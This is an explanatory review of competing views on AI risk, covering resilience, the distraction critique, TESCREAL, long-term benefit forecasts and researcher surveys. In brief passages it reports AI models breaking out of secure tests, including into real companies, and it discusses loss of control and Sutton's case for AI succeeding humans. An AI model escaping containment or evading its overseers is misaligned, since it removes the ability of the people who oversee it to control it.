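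Kapoor and Narayanan favour addressing AI risk through resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm whatever its source. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, one approach is to keep it out of the wrong hands. A resilient society would also have DNA suppliers screen their orders and hospitals prepare for outbreaks, which would help even if the model leaked. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation on this principle. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They count alignment as one defence among several and call resilience the most neglected.

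In July, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of scientific insight, though he allowed exceptions in narrow parts of mathematics. Within five months, those exceptions included the most famous problem in mathematics. He and his colleagues now stress the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work, citing a trial with only two research papers written by AI agents, both of which expert reviewers rejected.

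The claim about slow adoption has held up much better. Even after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a hospital adopting AI would still have to retrain nurses and change its rules on liability. Inferring from the mathematics that most jobs will disappear within two years skips the steps Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI company can use a new model on its own computers the day training ends. The models that broke out of their tests did so before customers were using them. Narayanan partly concedes this. He says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as from self-improving AI, though he doubts that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence. The normal-technology view is therefore mainly a forecast of the most likely course, with no attempt to estimate the probability of the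 others.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who accepts their forecast but sees a 5% chance of an irreversible loss of control might still want some of those measures, because resilience helps only if people can still recover. Much of the work they recommend, such as making computer systems harder to break into, would be useful in either case.

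They also worry more about handing power to AI than the word "normal" suggests. Narayanan said in July that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if every system was perfectly aligned. He wants laws to prevent it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes much the same danger but expresses doubt that governments competing with one another would pass such laws.

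## The view that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on a forecast of how AI will spread. Other critics object to how much attention, money and influence the prospect of catastrophe attracts, and to who benefits. A researcher could expect superintelligence within ten years and still think that a man arrested because of a faulty face match needs help first. Many of these critics also regard superintelligence as a fantasy, but that claim needs a separate argument.

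Some scholars raised this complaint before the open letters of 2023. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make catastrophe very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose title describes language models as stringing words together by probability without understanding them. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days.

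In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they wrote that the letter concerned imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, that synthetic media were flooding the world, and that a few people were gaining power at everyone else's expense. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring such harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

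The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' output. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not decide AI's future. They didn't want academics to decide it either, since many depend on Silicon Valley money. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

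They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society must adapt to whatever AI brings. They saw the race to build larger models as a series of profit-driven decisions that regulation can change, a view many people who fear superintelligence would share.

### The argument about ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then asked why companies want to build AGI. They trace the goal to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL after their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance humans. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

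*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument, which Gebru and Torres published in *First Monday* in 2024. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres find the eugenicists' preoccupation with ranking people by intelligence in the later TESCREAL movements too. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them, and some of that money has gone to building AGI. Gebru and Torres call the stories of utopia and extinction two sides of the same coin, because both present AGI as the most important project in the world.

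Torres, a former longtermist, explained at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* how counting every possible life equally makes almost any present harm look small. By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future. Raising the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁸ would then be worth 10¹⁰ lives, more than the about 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty.

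Few people who worry about AI need this arithmetic. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, points out that they generally expect very powerful AI well before 2100, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% has enough reason to worry for the sake of people already alive. Brennan also thinks the label "TESCREAL" lumps together people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that both assume AI will largely determine the future, and that pointing this out may be useful to outsiders.

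The history may help explain why some founders wanted AGI, but it can't show that AGI would be harmless or impossible. It also doesn't fit everyone who is worried. Gebru herself says that Hinton and Bengio came from outside these movements, and their fears grew mainly from what they saw neural networks do.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument about engineering, which doesn't rely on any claim about eugenics. An engineer can test a speech transcriber because its job is well defined, but nobody can write a full set of tests for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude that such a system can't be made safe and that researchers should build tools with a limited purpose. This argument would also appeal to someone afraid of losing control of AI, since a program that only transcribes speech is unlikely to escape human control.

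### Scarcity, hype and certainty

The distraction charge combines three arguments, one of which is that attention and money are limited. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the result "deferred justice", in which people already harmed by AI must wait until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

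Extinction warnings have reached politicians. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that a speech to the European Parliament repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning, and that the European Commission later appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. But this does not show that other concerns lost attention or funding. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research rather than work on biased algorithms. A parliament that takes up AI because of an alarming speech may also regulate hiring software.

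Critics who allege hype argue that a warning about extinction also advertises the product, because it implies that the software is powerful enough to be worth buying. Gebru and Torres add that a company can call itself a safety organisation and take credit for protecting humanity while releasing unsafe products. Gebru gives the example of Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company in the same year.

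Talk of powerful machines can also hide the people behind them. Gebru told TIME that many would like to believe in a conscious machine that runs without human labour, and called this part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on". At the Truthdig event she described a Kenyan worker who had filtered ChatGPT's output for five months and said the effect on his mental state had cost him his family. In their 2023 statement, she and her co-authors wrote that accountability belongs to the builders of AI systems, not the systems. For example, AI models have broken out of secure tests and into real companies. A headline saying that an AI had escaped would leave out the company that trained it and ran the test.

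However, a company can be responsible for an AI system that is itself dangerous, just as an owner is liable for a dog that bites. Preventing further harm requires understanding the system, as it would the dog. The claim that warnings inflate what AI can do was also easier to defend in 2023, before AI systems became more capable. But greater capability strengthens the demand for accountability, because a company's mistakes can do more damage.

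The remaining argument is that present harms are certain, since discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and misinformation already have victims. But an uncertain harm can have a larger expected toll. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Critics can fairly answer that the 1% is a guess and that nobody knows how much a given sum of money would reduce it, whereas a city can stop using face recognition tomorrow. Certainty therefore matters most when a harm has a known and inexpensive remedy.

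### Risks that researchers and the public already share

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London base their case more on democracy. The researchers they surveyed and the British public most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Few of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The team concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on risks "already of clear concern" instead of speculating about future ones. It also argues that a debate dominated by a few powerful voices alienates the public and keeps people out of decisions about AI.

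Agreement between researchers and the public on cybercrime is a good reason to begin public discussion with harms that people recognise. It is a weaker reason to stop studying other harms, because people mostly share concerns about things they have already seen. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, and we can infer little from this agreement about dangers that neither group had encountered by then.

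Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also recommend talking about nearer harms, but because they think it engages the public more effectively. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when AI threatens jobs, relationships or mental health. They say extinction warnings had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. If they are right, the warnings were too weak, at least until late 2025, to draw much of the public away from other causes.

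### Common causes, and employees with something to lose

One reply to the distraction charge is that present and catastrophic harms have the same source. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes all the main harms from AI to the concentration of power. According to the post, both present and existential harms would end if companies stopped developing AI and people stopped deploying it. A company in a hurry may release a biased hiring tool one year and a poorly controlled agent the next. Independent testing, disclosure and legal liability would give it reason to be more careful with both.

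The hype theory also does not easily explain why some employees give warnings at their own expense. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Slower development could also reduce the value of holdings owned by the staff who ask for it.

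Executives are a harder case, because they can warn about a product while selling it, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than their own firms. But a self-interested warning can still be true, so the speaker's motives are a reason to check the evidence for it rather than to dismiss it.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

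Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

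The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted *P* value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually rule out chance only if it is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
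| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
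| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem somewhat more credible, and in the first study they also raised concern about immediate risks. The only result that suggested distraction came from the second study, where participants who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study, where every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

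The paper's experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in taking the paper to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A participant can rate both risks highly, but a foundation has limited money and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Finding out whether existential risk takes money and political time from present harms would require a study of budgets and legislation.

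### Attempts to join the two camps

Researchers often call the two camps AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the camps can attack each other, ignore each other, share a conference without really talking, or look for common problems while being honest about their differences. The two researchers favour the last approach. To find common problems, they compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers.

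AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study systems whose decisions nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data and weak governance, but they often want different things from the same research. An ethics researcher may ask whether a rejected loan applicant can understand and challenge the decision, while a safety researcher looks inside the network for signs of what it will do next. A method that helps the safety researcher may be useless to the applicant. Other subjects belong mostly to one field. Ethics papers cover software that manages workers and the environmental harm from AI, while safety papers cover recursive self-improvement and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer.

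Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have become more like ethics papers over the years, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

The two camps overlap more in their subjects than in their collaborations. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps, so many of those connections could be lost if a few researchers left. Yet by their keyword count, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the divide may be less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests.

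More contact would not remove every conflict. Someone wrongly arrested because of an existing face-recognition system would not be helped by a pause in training larger models, nor would banning face recognition help control a superintelligence. Some remedies also work against each other. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, appeals to those who worry about concentrated power because it lets people outside the big companies use and study the model, but nobody can then recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

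*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes most of the conflict to misunderstandings and proposes an alliance against accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres would find such an alliance hard to accept, because they regard accelerationists and people who fear extinction as parts of one movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". On policy, though, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to either camp's moderates. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

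## The view that the long-term benefits will be very large

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written long essays on both the utopian and the catastrophic kinds of vision that Gebru and Torres distrust. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what AI could do for people if everything goes right, and few people who build AI have argued that case in as much detail. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers.

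### Why cheap experts might matter so much

Developing a better battery takes people who can think of new materials, make them, test them and use the results to decide what to try next. Such people are scarce, and each takes more than twenty years to educate. If a shortage of them is holding back batteries, medicines and fusion power, AI that did their work cheaply would remove that limit, because a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

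Economists have some evidence that the amount of research effort limits progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Rich countries kept up that pace by hiring more researchers, which they can't do forever. But the finding also suggests that a thousand times as many researchers would produce much less than a thousand times the progress.

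Amodei argues that once intelligence is plentiful, other things would limit progress, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot. Cells grow only so fast, physicists have many theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and laws and habits change slowly. He thinks AI would gradually find ways around some of these limits, for example by developing laboratory tests to replace animal experiments, but never around the laws of physics.

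### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies would direct experiments as well as analyse the results.

Amodei argues that biology advances mainly through the discovery of a few powerful techniques, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope. He estimates that scientists make about one such discovery a year and that these account for more than half of all progress. He thinks talent limits their number, because the same few researchers often make several and many begin as small projects that nobody thought promising. Most don't depend on each other, so scientists could pursue many at once. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least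 ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress would fit into one year, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei's main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the delay came from missing data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself names. Biologists only discovered what the system did in 2005, when they matched parts of it to the DNA of viruses, which required large collections of sequenced genomes that didn't exist in the 1980s.

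If he is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He is less confident about everything else. He thinks about half of the health benefits might reach even the poorest countries in the same 5 to 10 years, and calls economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because it improves propaganda and surveillance. In the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economy no longer makes sense, and he doesn't claim to know what should replace it.

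### The promise of November 2026

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that society was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He kept repeating the medical forecast, and in November he made a bolder one, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*). In the 2024 essay, he had counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, and had allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

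People who develop or study medicines objected at once. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health care, called the goal impossible, as Marcus (2026) reports in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Dave Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, said that biology was still largely unmapped and that the slowest step was proving in randomised trials that a drug works in people. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026) gives seven years as the usual length of human testing. On that schedule, a drug available by November 2036 would need to enter trials by late 2029, which leaves about three years for AI to find treatments for everything on Amodei's list.

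Amodei had answered part of this in 2024, arguing that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because they worked so well, but the trials were also quick because so many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught the virus. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so even a perfect preventive drug would need years of testing before enough people in the comparison group fell ill. A blood test that reliably predicted the disease could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that its predictions were reliable.

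Amodei's argument is therefore much stronger for discoveries than for cures. He came close to saying so later in November, when he conceded that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* points out that his bolder statement came from a video promoting Anthropic's sale of shares. In 2024 he said he seldom talked about AI's benefits because company heads who do so can sound like propagandists.

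### Hassabis and Kurzweil

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so, and that its effects could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times as fast. He has better evidence than most for his optimism. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, each of which could take a doctoral student years to determine in a laboratory.

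His own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, shows that a good prediction is still far from being a medicine. In January 2025 he hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of that year. Newsroom America reports that in December 2026 the company had just raised $5 billion but had not begun any human trials. Insilico Medicine has got further with an AI-designed drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *There is a nobler side to the AI hype* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) singles out this drug. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose slightly over twelve weeks among those on the highest dose and fell slightly among those on a placebo. That is promising, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug keeps people alive.

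In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. If it does edit genes, it would be the kind of tool that Amodei thinks drives progress across biology. AI has made far more progress in mathematics, where computers can check proofs without slow lab experiments.

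Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose promises helped prompt the 2009 AAAI panel, expects much larger benefits. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts human-level AI by 2029. He thinks tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and become a million times more intelligent. He also expects that medicine will soon add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people who look after themselves could live indefinitely.

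Kurzweil bases his dates on the steady exponential fall in the price of computing. This method has worked well for computers, and his date of 2029, which he first gave in a 1999 book, no longer looks eccentric. His medical forecasts have done badly. He also expected in that book that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, when the world average was about 73. His forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on medicine, and cheaper computing doesn't shorten clinical trials.

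### Researchers who welcome successors

While Kurzweil wants people to become more like machines, others would be content for machines to replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes. People would benefit from their work for a while, but the machines would eventually set out on their own while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec did not consider this a tragedy. He thought people who wanted to keep up could transfer their minds into machines, and he later suggested taxing automated companies to give everyone else a comfortable retirement.

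Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people should prepare for succession because it is coming. The steps in his argument marked "Disputed" are the ones critics have most reason to attack.

1. No government or organisation has a view of the world's future that everybody else follows. (Disputed as a reason why nobody can stop AI)
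2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will build superintelligence. (Disputed)
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power. (Disputed)

**Conclusion:** AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humans as they are now.

The first step supports the third only if restraint needs a world government, and sometimes it doesn't. Nobody appears to have cloned a human being, although many laboratories probably could. But AI is much more profitable than cloning, so Sutton may be right about AI. The fourth step is more plausible for a large gap in intelligence than for the small differences between people.

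Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome it. Sutton says people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

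One objection is that this argument counts the displacement of humanity as a success. Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured by humanity's kinship with AI. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would hand them the future for that reason. Sutton replied that people should avoid feeling entitled to a good future just because "we are here first". He added that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or governments, that humanity's record is poor, and that trying to control the whole future leads to conflict.

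These replies are a reasonable argument against trying to plan the next thousand years, but they don't show that a parent is greedy to want her children to survive the next thirty. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. But people can refuse a change only if they keep some control over it, and most would probably refuse to be replaced. So if he is serious about this condition, people would have to keep much of the control he otherwise asks them to give up.

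Moravec's comparison with children has a different weakness. Parents can be glad about their children's future partly because their children will enjoy it. Nobody knows whether machines would experience anything, and if they did not, they could not enjoy their future, however intelligent they were.

### Whether delay costs lives

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could save most of them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. This is a stronger version of Horvitz's point about patients dying while medical systems stayed in laboratories. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

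Bostrom's simplest model counts only people already alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well and ends ageing, they might have 1,400, which is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

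The model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so this isn't an argument for accepting a 97% risk. People could also build it later, when they know better how to control it. Bostrom's fuller models include that option, and under many assumptions the best course in them is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

Suppose we leave out the long lifespans. About 0.75% of the eight billion people alive die each year, so someone who cares only about saving as many of them as possible should accept a year's delay if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, removing less than a tenth of the risk would be enough. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should not accept a year's delay even if it removed all of the risk. The argument about delay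 therefore depends mostly on the size of the risk and on how much safer a year's work would make AI.

This calculation also exaggerates the harm of waiting. It assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death at once, and that medicine would make no progress without it. AlphaFold is far from a superintelligence, and people could keep using such tools while waiting.

The usual reply is that humanity can still have the benefits later, whereas it can't recover from extinction. But a woman who dies of cancer the year before a cure is found can't benefit later. The strength of the reply depends on whether future people count. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, if they count equally, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he notes that he left this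 perspective out and that it would matter to an overall judgment. One commenter on the paper expected people to quote the surgery comparison as general support for acceleration anyway.

### Optimists who expect danger

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls both Bostrom's paper and a recent essay by Amodei accelerationist, and finds the position "abhorrent". Yet Amodei complained in 2024 that people took him for a "doomer", and in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He says he concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. Hassabis, who hopes to cure all disease, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

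Researchers can consistently expect both large benefits and serious dangers from advanced AI. A system that could design a drug for any disease could probably also design a weapon, and one that could run a laboratory without supervision would be harder to stop.

Researchers called optimists also want quite different things. LeCun and Sutton both think the public is too afraid of AI, but LeCun expects people to stay in charge and Sutton expects them not to. An optimist may also be seriously worried. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 48% of respondents who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

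## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In surveys of the field, many researchers expect large benefits from advanced AI and also think there is a real chance of catastrophe. The proportion depends on which researchers the organisers reach and what they ask, so a percentage from one of these surveys means little without the question that was asked.

### Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied.

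Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI less strictly than ESPAI later did. A machine qualified if it could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", regardless of cost. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040, and a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of its arrival.

Respondents then assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 52% to the two good outcomes, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 18% to an extremely bad one, described in the question as an existential catastrophe.

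That 18% depends a lot on which groups were surveyed. The 72 respondents from the AGI conferences gave the worst outcome a 24% chance on average, while the 29 who replied from the most-cited list gave it 8%. Even the 8% is uncertain, because one of those 29 switching from 0% to 100% would raise the average by more than three percentage points.

### ESPAI in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). The researchers were not selected for their interest in AGI.

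Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to judge its overall effect on humanity "in the long run". They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% probability.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same median of 5%, and notes that Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question. The combined forecast gave HLMI even odds of existing by 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. This had changed little from the forecast of 2061 six years earlier.

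### What 2,778 researchers expected in 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the largest survey in the series. The organisers added four more conferences and journals and found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of those they contacted, 15% took part. Most respondents saw only a random subset of the questions, so the number of answers varies a lot by question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When respondents were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, one of several signs that wording strongly affects the answers. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI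 eleven years earlier than the others.

Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem, and 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one such problem, in November 2026, three years after the survey. The forecasts for mathematics were therefore far too slow. This is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late as well, though a weaker one than it may seem, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. Nobody yet knows whether the forecast of 17 years for wiring a new house was also too slow.

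Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, progress will speed up further progress and become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The 299 people who saw this question were split, and the median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. On a separate question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance 30 years after.

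### What they thought of the outcome

In 2023, 2,704 researchers answered the question about long-run effects. Of these, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 58.6% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

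The phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is vague, because a respondent could have a lasting dictatorship or a world war in mind. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent therefore also got one of three more direct questions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but they differed in the cause and time frame.

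| Cause and time span | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. On the vaguer question, 38% did. These results are the source of the often repeated statement that 38% to 51% of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome. The figures cover only the people who answered, about one in seven of those contacted.

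If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 13% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%, mostly because of the person who answered 60%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are, which is useful if they might know something that others don't, but misleading if they are simply unusual.

Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But answers to the two direct questions that Grace and colleagues asked in both years hardly changed. The average went from 15.7% to 16.2% on one and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other, and both medians stayed the same. The direct questions had only about 150 answers each in 2022, so a modest fall could have gone undetected. Together, the two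 sets of results are only weak evidence that researchers were becoming less afraid of extinction.

### Other worries and what to do about them

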